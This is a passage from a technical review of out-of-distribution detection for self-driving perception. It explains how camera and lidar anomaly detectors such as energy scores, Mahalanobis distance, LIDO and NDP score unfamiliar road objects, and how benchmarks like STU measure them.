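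COSTARR can recover information that the final layer discards, but not information that the encoder never extracted. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to address this by going back to the image or to an earlier layer of the network. They use a type of network whose calculation for each input reduces to a single set of weights. If these weights match the input poorly, the network's output probably doesn't account for part of the input, and the anomaly score rises. Two objects with the same final features can therefore receive different scores.

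The benefit depended on the kind of anomaly. On photographs of manufactured items with defects, the method had an AUROC of 89.3, compared with 86.4 for a leading detector based on familiarity. A specialised defect detector reached 99.1. On photographs of different car models, the method scored 90.5 and the familiarity detector scored 90.8.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the problem, because the usual detectors measure something other than the probability that an input belongs to a new class. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known class to choose.

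Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an input x,

P(new | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(new) / P(familiar)].

We can use training data from the known classes to estimate p(x | familiar), how common an input x is among familiar objects. The data contain no information about p(x | new), how common x is among new objects. If an object is shaped like a pedestrian, the probability that it is new depends on how often new objects have that shape.

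Li and colleagues measured how often classifiers are uncertain about familiar images or confident about new ones. Some familiar images are ambiguous, such as photographs showing objects from several known classes. Logit-based detectors separated these from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many new images also received confident labels. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector based on the highest class probability accepted an average of 66.5% of new images across 14 networks and three test collections.

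The team used an oracle like the one described earlier to measure what the features contained. They call the remaining error "irreducible", which is slightly too strong because this oracle was limited to a flat boundary in feature space.

Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used the new images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection of new images made the detector worse on others. The leg-gap measurement had the same limitation.

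A more direct solution is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as belonging to neither known class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Existing detectors can still be useful under their argument, because unfamiliar objects often have unusual features or uncertain labels. This is why the highest logit reached an AUROC of 0.883 in Dietterich and Guyer's test. But the argument does show that a detector's success depends on which new objects appear, so a good result on one collection may not hold for another.

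### The same errors in street scenes

The lidar recordings of Nekrasov and colleagues include a chair standing on the road. Their network labelled it "other vehicle" with a high logit, so a detector that flags objects with low logits would miss it. Nekrasov and colleagues report that networks commonly label large unfamiliar objects as pedestrians or vehicles, and suggest that familiar surroundings contribute to the high confidence.

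Labeling an unfamiliar object as part of the road is more dangerous than giving it the wrong object label, which would at least show a planner that something is there. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports a test of this error on 1,111 photographs of real road obstacles that were absent from the training data. The networks had to label each pixel with one of three broad classes, including drivable ground.

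Two standard networks, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B0, labelled 60.2% and 69.4% of the obstacle pixels as drivable. The researchers' own network, SemMap, mislabelled 35.0% this way. The standard networks' confidence was low mainly along the borders between classes, so it gave little warning in the middle of an obstacle. SemMap measures confidence by how closely a pixel's features match those of a class, and its confidence was clearly low on the obstacles it had mislabelled. The result therefore depends on the network's design as well as its training data. These are percentages of pixels, so they don't show how many whole obstacles each network missed.

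A network that labels points or pixels separately can also break an unfamiliar object into familiar pieces. *ConvBKI* (2023), which describes a method for building labelled 3D maps, includes an off-road scene in which a tractor appears on the map as a cluster of pole, bush, grass and tree. Its wheels resembled poles or people, and its body a bush. In this case, the map also showed high uncertainty at the tractor's position, which a vehicle could use as a warning.

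Many newer networks predict whole objects as a set of masks. Each mask covers a group of pixels or points and has one class label, and the network can leave some masks unused. A detector called RbA ("rejected by all") gives its highest anomaly score to places that no mask covers.

*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) argues that such networks find unknown objects only as leftover pixels, because they are trained to produce masks that cover known classes. These pixels may not form a complete object. For example, if the road mask covers the lower half of a box, only the upper half remains. A low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one leaves fragments or misses the object.

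If a mask covers the whole object with a familiar label, as can happen with the chair, no part of the object is left over. This may help explain why RbA had an AUROC of only 66.4 on Nekrasov and colleagues' lidar scans, compared with 84.5 for the highest logit from the same type of network.

Shoeb and colleagues use segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained on more than a billion masks to outline objects without naming them. They compare each segment's features with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 examples of obstacles, then choose the closer group. This amounts to estimating the p(x | new) that ordinary training leaves out. They report better detection of whole obstacles than earlier methods on two benchmarks. But the method needs labelled obstacles, and it can fail on an object that resembles the road more than it resembles any of those obstacles.

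### Large self-supervised models

Self-supervised training doesn't use class labels. A network might learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to produce similar features for two different crops of the same picture. Either task can reward it for learning details it wouldn't need to tell the known classes apart, such as the difference between fabric and painted metal. In principle, this addresses the weakness that made dogs look like cats to the three-class network.

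Learned features have improved. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large self-supervised model trained on internet images, with ImageNet as the familiar data. They scored each image by its highest class probability and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With DINOv2, this method accepted 56.2% of images from a difficult collection of new classes, compared with 77.4% for ResNet-50, a smaller network trained with labels. On photographs of textures, it accepted 48.0% with DINOv2 and 66.2% with ResNet-50.

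Part of such an improvement may come from pretraining images that already contain the supposedly new objects. The difficult collection consists of images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K improved sharply on this collection, even though their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Pretraining on as many kinds of object as possible is useful for a vehicle, but it is a problem for a test, because a cattle trough that appears in the pretraining images is no longer out of distribution in the sense used here.

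Rabinowitz and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because Hiera-H was pretrained on ImageNet alone. Using the highest class probability, Hiera-H reached 74.4% accuracy on the mixture of ImageNet and NINCO images, compared with 67.5% for ResNet-50. This accuracy also counts correct labels for known objects, so not all of the gain reflects better detection of new ones.

Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error (one minus AUROC) on the difficult collection was more than 5%. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse, but selecting the relevant features using the new images closed much of the gap. The larger model had learned more of the properties that distinguish new objects, but the detector could not identify in advance which of them would matter for the next new object.

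## How do out-of-distribution detectors score an object?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each object, pixel or lidar point an OOD score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Some detectors calculate the score from the logits or features of an ordinary classifier. Others compare several networks, look for places that no known class accounts for, or compare a photograph with a redrawn version of it. Any of these methods can also use a network trained on examples of outliers.

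### Scores from the logits

The softmax probability of class k depends on the logits ℓ of all the known classes:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

The three simplest scores need only these numbers. Written so that a higher score means a less familiar object, they are

- maximum softmax probability: 1 − maxₖ pₖ
- maximum logit: −maxₖ ℓₖ
- energy: −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

The first score is high when no class has a clear lead over the others. The second is high when even the best-supported class has little evidence. The third is high when the total evidence for all the classes is small.

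Suppose a classifier knows pedestrians, poles and cars. It sees a nearby pedestrian, a closed parasol, which is a new kind of object, and a distant pedestrian who could easily be a pole:

| Object | Logits (pedestrian, pole, car) | Top probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pedestrian | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | −8.0 |
| Closed parasol | 3, −3, −4 | 0.997 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Distant pedestrian | 8, 7.8, 1 | 0.55 | 8 | −8.6 |

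Each of the parasol's logits is 5 lower than the nearby pedestrian's. Softmax gives the two objects exactly the same probabilities, because lowering every logit by the same amount divides every exponential in the formula by the same number, which cancels out. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the other two scores depend on the overall size of the logits. This helps them detect new objects, which tend to activate fewer familiar features and so have lower logits.

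A softmax-based detector would flag the distant pedestrian, which is familiar but ambiguous, and accept the parasol. The energy score rates the pedestrian as the most familiar of the three objects because two classes contribute evidence.

*From Pixel to Mask*, a survey by Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), explains that softmax also has trouble with long lists of similar classes. If the list contained four types of car and a car had a logit of 8 for each, no type could have a probability above 0.25.

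The maximum logit avoids this but assumes that logits are comparable across classes. Suppose the top logit averages 12 for real cars, with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 for real bicycles. A threshold low enough to accept an average bicycle would also accept an unfamiliar object labelled "car" with a logit of 7, although that is 2.5 standard deviations below the average for real cars. A variant called standardised max logits corrects for this by subtracting the predicted class's mean and dividing by that class's standard deviation.

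Scores that keep the size of the logits do not always work better than the softmax score. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) tested these scores on nuScenes, a set of 32-beam lidar recordings from Boston and Singapore. It treated rare types of object, such as debris, strollers and bicycle racks, as unfamiliar, and removed every scene containing one from the training data. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known objects, 44.6% of unfamiliar objects also passed with the softmax score, 55.9% with the maximum logit and 73.8% with the energy score.

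This may be because many of these objects resembled several known classes at once. For example, the original detector found a bicycle and several pedestrians where there was one stroller. Such mixed evidence lowers the top probability but makes the object look more familiar by its energy score. The test covered only objects that the lidar detector had found, so the percentages exclude any it missed.

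All three scores fail when an unfamiliar object produces one high logit and low ones for the other classes, just as a typical member of a known class does.

### Distance in feature space

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an object's features z are from the nearest class:

S(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

where μₖ is the mean feature vector of class k and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within a class.

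Suppose the length and width of cars have a correlation of 0.9. A car one standard deviation above average in both length and width has a distance (the square root of the score) of about 1.0. An object one standard deviation longer but one standard deviation narrower than the average car has a distance of about 4.5, because that combination is rare even though each measurement is ordinary by itself.

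This score needs statistics from the training data, which a company that buys its perception software from a supplier may not have. How well it works also depends on which layer of the network supplies the features. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues found that it worked much better with features from the main body of their network than with the logits (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, 2022).

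They inserted four groups of objects into KITTI scans, keeping only objects that a lidar detector mistook for a car, pedestrian or cyclist with a confidence above 0.3. They also tested a normalising flow, a network that estimates how common a set of features is among known objects. The AUROC of each score, in percent, was:

| Inserted objects | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|
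| Simulated objects | 96.0 | 88.3 | 93.6 |
| Objects that KITTI's own scoring ignores | 95.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Plants, bike racks and signs mistaken for pedestrians | 82.8 | 72.5 | 91.7 |
| Scooters, diggers and other unusual vehicles | 83.2 | 88.3 | 85.4 |

Each of the three scores was the best for at least one group. The softmax score did poorly on the roadside objects because the detector was often confident about them. It labelled one bike rack "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.86. Huang and colleagues suggest combining several scores, but they did not test a combination.

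### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should agree on how to label objects like those in the training data, but training doesn't teach them to agree on unfamiliar ones.

Let p̄ₖ be the average probability that M networks give to class k. The usual score is the entropy of the average,

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ,

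which is highest when all the classes are equally probable. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves only their disagreement:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

Suppose three networks classify the parasol. One gives 90% to "pedestrian", another 90% to "pole" and the last 90% to "car", with 5% for each remaining class. The average is one third per class, so H(p̄) is 1.10, and D is 0.70. If all three networks instead gave one third to every class, H(p̄) would still be 1.10, reflecting the object's ambiguity, but D would be zero because their predictions would be identical.

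The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they could fit the training data without learning the feature that sets a new object apart. Huang and colleagues measured disagreement with dropout, a substitute that needs less computation because it runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Its AUROC was 60.5% overall and only 45.0% for the simulated objects. A score below 50% means the runs tended to disagree less about these objects than about familiar ones.

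Full ensembles are slow. When Mosco and colleagues ran three networks in sequence on STU scans, each scan took 2.6 seconds. Running them in parallel reduced this to 0.88 seconds, still too slow for a lidar that produces ten scans a second. Their ensemble averages the three networks' logits before computing the entropy, so it measures overall uncertainty rather than just the disagreement among the networks.

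### Unclaimed areas and redrawn images

Networks that divide a scene into masks allow a different kind of score. Suppose mask n covers point x with a strength mₙ(x) between 0 and 1, and gives class k a probability pₙ(k). The total support for class k at that point is

Lₖ(x) = Σₙ pₙ(k) mₙ(x).

The "rejected by all" score, RbA, is −Σₖ σ(Lₖ(x)), where Lₖ(x) is the support for class k at point x and σ is a function that limits how much any one class can contribute. If a road mask covers a point with strength 0.95 and is 98% certain of its label, the road class has a support of 0.93, so the point has a low score and is treated as familiar. If the only masks near a box cover it with strengths of 0.1 and 0.05, its total support is at most 0.15, so its score is high.

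On the STU scans, RbA caught 95% of the anomalous points only by flagging all of the familiar ones too. This could happen if masks for familiar classes covered more than 5% of the anomalous points so fully that those points scored as low as ordinary road.

Image reconstruction starts from a similar idea. A typical method labels every pixel of a photograph, then gives only the label map to a second network, which has learned to draw realistic street scenes from such maps. If the first network labels a box as road, the second draws an empty road there. The score at each pixel is the difference between the original and the drawing:

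S(x) = d(original at x, drawing at x).

The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of difference between the original image and its reconstruction. A label map doesn't record colour, so a red car may be reconstructed as blue, and comparing colours directly would flag it. Many methods therefore compare features from an image-recognition network or train a separate network to recognise meaningful differences. Zhao and colleagues report that reconstruction can still fail when the label map is noisy, and that one road-specific version raises false alarms on thin structures. They note that interest in these methods has declined.

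Attempts to reduce false alarms can bring back the weaknesses of softmax. A method called SynthCP keeps the difference score only where the classifier's top probability p is below a limit, and uses 1 − p everywhere else. If the classifier labels the parasol "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.997, the parasol's score becomes 0.003, however different the drawing looks.

### Training with outliers

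All of these scores can work with a network trained only on known classes. Outlier exposure also trains the network on examples from outside those classes, so that it responds to them differently.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, borrowed outliers from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They excluded pictures containing people, cars or other known classes and kept 1,489. They then continued training a street-scene network on a mixture of about one COCO picture to ten street scenes. For street scenes, the network minimised the usual classification loss. For each pixel of an outlier picture, it minimised

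−(1/q) Σₖ log pₖ,

where q is the number of classes. This loss is smallest when every class has the same probability. With three classes, the parasol's logits would give a loss of 4.34, while equal probabilities would give the minimum, 1.10.

The team used entropy as the score and tested it on LostAndFound, which contains photographs of small obstacles on real roads. Training with outliers raised average precision (AP) from 0.46 to 0.76. On Fishyscapes Static, which contains street photographs with pasted-in objects, AP rose from 0.28 to 0.81. Accuracy on the known classes fell by only about one percentage point, but it fell by four in a weaker network.

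Chan and colleagues state that the test objects came from different classes than the training outliers. This is doubtful for Fishyscapes Static, whose pasted objects come from PASCAL VOC. PASCAL VOC and COCO both include objects such as dogs, chairs and sofas, so some of the larger gain may come from this overlap.

The trained network also raised many false alarms, so the team added a second classifier, a simple linear model that uses hand-built features. The program groups neighbouring high-entropy pixels into segments and measures properties such as their size and average uncertainty. The linear model uses these measurements to classify each segment as a real obstacle or a false alarm. At one threshold, this reduced false alarms from 8,068 to 290 but increased missed obstacles from 191 to 308. The team trained the linear model on labelled segments from LostAndFound itself, so it may be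 less accurate on other roads.

Some later methods protect accuracy on known classes by freezing the original network and training a separate part to detect outliers. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two outputs can then contradict each other, for example when the detector flags an area that the original network labels as road. The planner would have to choose between them.

#### Void regions

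Borrowing outliers is harder for lidar because pasted objects can have the wrong point density, leave no shadow behind them, or reflect light differently from the rest of the scan. A simpler source of outliers is void regions, the parts of the training recordings that annotators left unlabelled or excluded from the known classes. They come from the right sensor and require no extra data collection.

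However, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* that void regions contain mostly a few kinds of object, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. A detector can learn to recognise these and still be poor at finding a mattress. Chan and colleagues report the same problem with the unlabelled parts of street photographs.

Treating void regions as an extra class can also make the network worse at segmenting the known classes. In one comparison on STU, it reduced panoptic quality on those classes from 52.7 to 27.0.

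#### Resized objects

Kösel and colleagues made outliers by distorting known objects. Their program picks half of the labelled objects that have at least five points in a scan, and rescales each one's length, width and height separately. Each dimension has an 80% chance of shrinking to between 0.1 and 0.5 times its original size, and a 20% chance of growing to between 1.5 and 3 times. A car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high might become a pillar 1.35 metres long, 0.72 wide and 3 high.

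A small network then learns to separate real objects from distorted ones, using the main detector's features, box, logits and label for each object. The main detector doesn't change. On the nuScenes test described above, this method accepted 37.0% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 44.6% for the softmax score. AP rose from 13.7 to 24.7, but AUROC hardly changed.

The small network's errors reflect how the team made the outliers. A stretched car can look like a truck, so the network may learn to treat unusual trucks as outliers. In one scene, it flagged a mail delivery truck.

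### LIDO

The LIDO detector of Mosco and colleagues trains without any outliers. It tries to arrange the features of known classes so that anything else stands out:

1. A network computes features for every lidar point. Two output layers turn these into two vectors, f and f′, each with one entry per known class.
2. The first output layer trains as an ordinary classifier, so f contains the logits. During each pass through the training data, the program averages f over the correctly classified points of each class, giving more weight to points with a high top logit. The result is the class's prototype, cₖ.
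3. In the next pass, the loss 1 − cos(f, cₖ) pulls each point's vector towards the direction of its class's prototype.
4. The second output layer learns to turn the average f′ of each class towards the class's own prototype and away from the others.
5. A final loss, max(r − ‖f′‖², 0), penalises known points whose vectors have a squared length below r. This pushes them away from the origin.

To score a new point, LIDO combines direction, uncertainty and length. The first part of the score is

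s₁ = [1 − maxₖ cos(f, cₖ)] × H(p) / log C,

where C is the number of known classes and dividing by log C keeps the entropy between 0 and 1. The program also rescales s₁ by its highest value. The second part is

s₂ = max(0, 1 − ‖f′‖² / r),

and the final score is (s₁ + s₂) / 2.

Suppose r = 5, and a point on a mattress has a similarity of 0.6 to the nearest prototype, a scaled entropy of 0.5 and a squared length of 2. Without the rescaling, s₁ is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2 and s₂ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, so the final score is 0.4. A familiar point close to its prototype, with a confident label and a squared length of 6, scores almost zero.

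Because s₁ is a product, it is high only when the direction is unusual *and* the label is uncertain. Detecting a mattress with a confident label would therefore depend almost entirely on s₂. But LIDO's training doesn't shorten the vectors of unfamiliar objects. An earlier image method that inspired LIDO did this by pulling void regions towards the origin, but LIDO doesn't train on void regions. It relies on the network not having learned to lengthen the vectors of new objects, so an object with familiar features could still have a long vector.

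Mosco and colleagues tested the parts separately on STU's validation scenes. With ordinary training and the maximum logit as the score, the same network had an AP of 0.97. Trained with all the losses, it reached 14.8 with s₁ alone, 16.7 with s₂ alone and 27.5 with the two combined, so the two parts evidently detect different points.

The length score, s₂, also has a weakness that doesn't show in the combined score. It is exactly zero for every vector with a squared length above r. When the team used s₂ alone, catching 95% of anomalous points meant flagging every familiar point, which suggests that more than 5% of the anomalous points had squared lengths above r.

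Arranging the features this way makes LIDO less accurate on known classes. Average overlap with the correct labels fell from 65.0% to 61.3% on scans based on SemanticKITTI, and from 72.8% to 60.6% on those based on nuScenes. LIDO is fast, however, processing an STU scan in 90 milliseconds.

### Neural Distribution Prior

The Neural Distribution Prior (NDP) of Li and colleagues does train with outliers, which it makes from the road surface in each scan:

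1. The program picks a random road point and collects the points within a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres.
2. It lays Perlin noise over this patch. Perlin noise is a random pattern that varies smoothly from place to place, like the heights of rolling hills, and computer graphics often use it for natural textures.
3. It selects the points with the highest 30% of noise values.
4. It raises each selected point in proportion to its noise value, by up to 40 centimetres.
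5. It keeps the largest connected group of raised points and labels it as an outlier.

The result is an irregular bump. It isn't a realistic lidar measurement, because a solid bump would hide some of the road behind it and the program doesn't remove the hidden points. But the method requires no outside data, and no two bumps are the same.

The network then computes two sets of logits, one for the K known classes and another K for outliers. Let A be the sum of exp(ℓ) over the known-class logits, and B the same sum over the outlier logits. The basic score, called extended energy, is

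S = log[(A + B) / A].

The score is about 0.01 if B is a hundredth of A, 0.69 if they are equal, and 2.4 if B is ten times A. Adding the same number to every logit leaves this score unchanged, as with softmax. But here the network has learned what evidence for an outlier looks like, so it doesn't have to infer that an object is an outlier from weak evidence for known classes.

#### Reweighting by class

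Lidar data contains far more points from some classes than others. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of SemanticKITTI's points, while people, bicycles and traffic signs each account for less than 1%. A network may be less certain about rare classes even when they are familiar, so the same score can be normal for a bicycle but suspicious for a patch of road.

NDP multiplies the basic score by a weight w that depends on the point's logits. The network stores a learned vector of 16 numbers for each class, which represents the typical pattern of logits for that class. It compresses the point's logits into a vector e, also with 16 numbers, and compares e with the stored vectors. From the comparison, it computes an average z, in which the best-matching classes count most. The weight is

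w = ReLU(a · [e, z]) + 1,

where a is learned.

The ReLU term is never negative, so the weight is at least 1 and can raise a score but not lower it. If a bicycle point and a road point both have a basic score of 0.2, the network could learn to keep the bicycle point's score at 0.2 and triple the road point's to 0.6.

In a test with the ordinary energy score, learned weights raised AP on STU's validation scenes from 56.9, without weights, to 66.5. An existing method that instead adjusts scores by how common each class is in the training data lowered AP to 23.9.

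AP also depended on the choice of score. With learned weights, it was 27.9 for entropy, 66.5 for energy and 74.2 for extended energy.

#### Using void regions cautiously

NDP also trains on void regions, but with a weaker loss. The network estimates the probability that each void point is an outlier, and the loss applies only while this probability is below 0.9.

Li and colleagues present 0.9 as a "soft" label that reflects how unreliable void regions are, but a target of 1.0 worked almost as well, with an AP of 73.1 instead of 74.2. The form of the loss may matter more. The loss for a void point can't exceed 0.9, whereas the loss for bumps grows without limit as the network becomes more confident that they are familiar. If void points had the same unbounded loss, void regions full of ordinary-looking objects could dominate the training.

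### Where NDP's improvement comes from

Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of NDP and tested each version on STU's validation scenes:

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void regions alone | 94.54 | 22.51 | 2.09 |
| Void regions and bumps, both with the stronger loss | 98.47 | 8.28 | 11.03 |
| No class weights | 99.18 | 3.02 | 58.69 |
| Bumps without void regions | 99.32 | 1.92 | 67.10 |
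| Full method | 99.53 | 1.43 | 74.24 |

FPR95 is the percentage of familiar points that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Replacing void regions with bumps raised AP by 65 points, about nine-tenths of the difference between the worst version and the full method. Adding void regions to the bumps raised AP by another 7 points when the network used them cautiously, but lowered it by 56 points when the network treated them the same way as bumps.

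Much of the improvement therefore comes from an assumption about what hazards look like. A bump is a compact shape that rises at most 40 centimetres from the road, which reasonably describes many of the low hazards in STU. The network was trained on shapes similar to the test objects, though not on the objects themselves.

NDP also flags armchairs, fallen branches and roadside rubbish bins, so it has learned more than the bumps themselves. But its advantage was smaller on SemanticKITTI, where the "unfamiliar" objects are two catch-all classes of structures and other items: its AP was 70.1, compared with 61.7 for the best earlier method tested. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the limited variety of these classes. Another possibility is that learning from bumps on the road helps less with detecting objects elsewhere.

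Adding bumps does not guarantee a good result, however. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had already trained a detector called REL on raised patches of road in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their program pulled each patch towards the sensor to make it more compact, then raised its points by random amounts between 25 and 75 centimetres. REL's AP on the same validation scenes was 10.7, compared with 1.5 when the team used unlabelled points instead.

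REL's score is log(B / A), which ranks points in the same order as extended energy. AP depends only on this order, so the difference between REL's AP of 10.7 and the 58.7 of NDP without class weights must come from the training or the network, not the score formula. The two methods trained on bumps of different shapes, and NDP gave outlier points 10,000 times the weight of ordinary ones, compared with 100 times in REL. Training NDP's network on REL's bumps, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the shape matters.

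A broader test would group hazards by how closely they resemble the bumps. A cable hanging across the lane doesn't rise from the road, and a pothole sinks below it. If NDP found boxes and branches much more reliably than cables and potholes, its high AP would depend on the kinds of hazard in the test.

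## How well do these detectors work on real roads?

The newest lidar detectors can rank points on unfamiliar objects above nearly all of the familiar points around them, even in recordings from real streets, but outlining whole objects is harder. On the hidden test scenes of STU, the main lidar benchmark, NDP reached an average precision of 61.31 in April 2026 but matched only about a quarter of the objects.

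### What the metrics measure

Suppose a detector scores ten lidar points, three from a bucket (B) and seven from the road (R), and ranks them from most to least anomalous:

B R B R R B R R R R

To compute AUROC, we pair each bucket point with each road point. The bucket point ranks higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, so AUROC is 81%.

To compute FPR95, we lower the threshold until it flags at least 95% of the bucket points, which here means all three. That threshold also flags three of the seven road points, so FPR95 is 43%.

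For AP, we stop at each bucket point and calculate the precision of the ranking so far. This gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 72%.

If each road point becomes 1,000 road points with the same score, AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, because they depend only on the share of road points that rank above the bucket points. AP falls to 33%, because 1,000 road points now rank ahead of the second bucket point and 3,000 ahead of the third.

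Real scans are more like the second case, so Li and colleagues, who developed NDP, prefer AP to AUROC when anomalies are rare. A random ranking has an AUROC of 50% however rare the anomalies are, but its AP is roughly the share of points that are anomalous, which is about 0.05% in STU's validation scenes.

AP on STU also pools the points from all scans, so a nearby chair with 300 points counts as much as 60 distant objects with five points each.

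Object-level metrics give every object the same weight. The program groups flagged points into predicted objects, and a prediction matches a real object if they overlap by more than 50%. The overlap is the number of points they share divided by the number of points in either. Suppose a box returns 40 points, and the prediction contains 30 of them plus 25 road points. The overlap is 30/65, or 46%, so the box counts as missed and the prediction counts as a false alarm, even though the detector flagged most of the box's points. With only 10 road points, the overlap would be 60% and the box would count as found. Object-level recall is the share of real objects that have a match.

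### Camera benchmarks

Researchers tested road-anomaly detectors on photographs for years before they had a comparable lidar benchmark. Nekrasov and colleagues list the main camera collections:

| Benchmark | Images (test / validation) | Source of the unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 1,068 in total | Placed on five streets |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 / 100 | Taken from LostAndFound |
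| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 / 30 | Pasted into street photographs |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly21 | 100 / 10 | Photographs from the web |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle21 | 382 / 30 | Placed on nine streets |

Most of these benchmarks treat Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, as the training data. To keep the test objects unfamiliar, they use kinds that Cityscapes doesn't label. But an unlabelled object can still appear in the background of a training photograph.

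Extra training data can leak more information about the test. Camera detectors are commonly trained on outliers made by pasting objects from COCO into Cityscapes scenes, as Li and colleagues describe in their paper on REL. Fishyscapes Static also consists of Cityscapes scenes with pasted objects, so these detectors train on images much like those in the test. They might do well partly by recognising the edges of a pasted object. RoadAnomaly21 has a different weakness. Its photographs come from the web, as does the training data of many large image models, so a model may already have trained on the same or similar pictures.

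The benchmarks also overlap. Fishyscapes reuses part of LostAndFound, and the newer OoDIS benchmark combines test images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Good results on all of them are therefore weaker evidence than good results on the same number of independent benchmarks.

OoDIS adds labels so that detectors must find individual objects instead of anomalous pixels. The top three entries on the object-detection leaderboard of CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) scored 36.22, 11.14 and 1.24 in December 2024. Later entries may have done better, but the wide gaps between these scores suggest that methods for finding individual objects were still at an early stage.

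Nekrasov and colleagues also ran four camera detectors on STU's validation scenes, using only the front camera and the lidar points within its view. The camera version of RbA, the method that looks for areas no mask covers, had the best AP, 37.12. The lidar version scored only 1.64 on the full scans. The two scores cover different sets of points, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the photographs contained useful information the lidar detector lacked.

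The camera detectors also raised many false alarms. RbA had an FPR95 of 75.21%, much worse than the lidar detector REL's 9.60%. REL's AP, however, was only 10.68. A detector that ranks half of the anomalous points near the top and the rest far lower can do well on AP, which depends heavily on the top of the ranking, but very badly on FPR95, which depends on the anomalous points it ranks lowest.

Some of the false alarms came from differences between the Cityscapes and STU labels. Cityscapes leaves car parks and the backs of traffic signs unlabelled, while STU labels them as familiar. A camera detector that flagged the back of a sign was responding to something it had never been trained to classify, but the evaluation counted this as an error.

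### How STU keeps its objects unfamiliar

STU contains 70 recordings with anomalies. In two of them, Nekrasov and colleagues came across the object, such as a bucket on a highway, during normal driving. They staged the other 68 on quiet roads. Two spotters watched for traffic, a third person placed the objects, and a driver recorded the scene at up to 50 kilometres an hour. The objects included chairs, ladders, umbrellas, yoga mats and swimming noodles.

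The team chose these objects by going through the miscellaneous items in its training scans and the debris and movable-object classes in nuScenes, and avoiding anything that overlapped with them. This is a stricter check than leaving a class off the list of labels, but it did not exclude every similar object. The team says SemanticKITTI's miscellaneous class includes rubbish bins and small pots, and the objects it staged include indoor rubbish bins and pots. The individual objects are different, but a detector trained on void regions may already have been trained on similar shapes.

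STU excludes unlabelled objects such as parking meters from its scoring, so a detector can flag every one of them without penalty. A vehicle on an ordinary street would have to deal with those alarms.

The team released 19 recordings for validation and kept the labels of the other 51 hidden. Researchers can test many versions of a detector on the validation scenes and publish the best one, which makes validation results somewhat optimistic. Hiding the labels reduces this problem for the other 51 scenes, but they come from the same project, with the same vehicle and the same way of staging objects, so they don't show how a detector would perform in another country or with another sensor.

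### Results on STU

Validation scores rose rapidly between 2025 and late 2026. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Detector | Date | AP | FPR95 | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 2025 | 6.94 | 37.34 | 17.70 |
| REL | November 2025 | 10.68 | 9.60 | 49.34 |
| LIDO | April 2026 | 27.53 | 34.86 | 31.92 |
| NDP | April 2026 | 74.24 | 1.43 | 50.50 |
| COVAL | 2026 | 89.00 | 0.13 | 67.92 |
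| ReinSeg | November 2026 | 35.67 | 10.61 | Not reported |
| RGDB | November 2026 | 90.03 | 0.08 | 65.71 |

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) presents an addition to LIDO that uses camera images. NDP and COVAL both score far higher than ReinSeg, but the paper leaves them out of its comparison. It is also uncertain whether ReinSeg outperforms REL. The paper lists REL's FPR95 as 11.60%, slightly worse than ReinSeg's 10.61%, but the table above uses the 9.60% listed in the RGDB paper, which would make REL slightly better.

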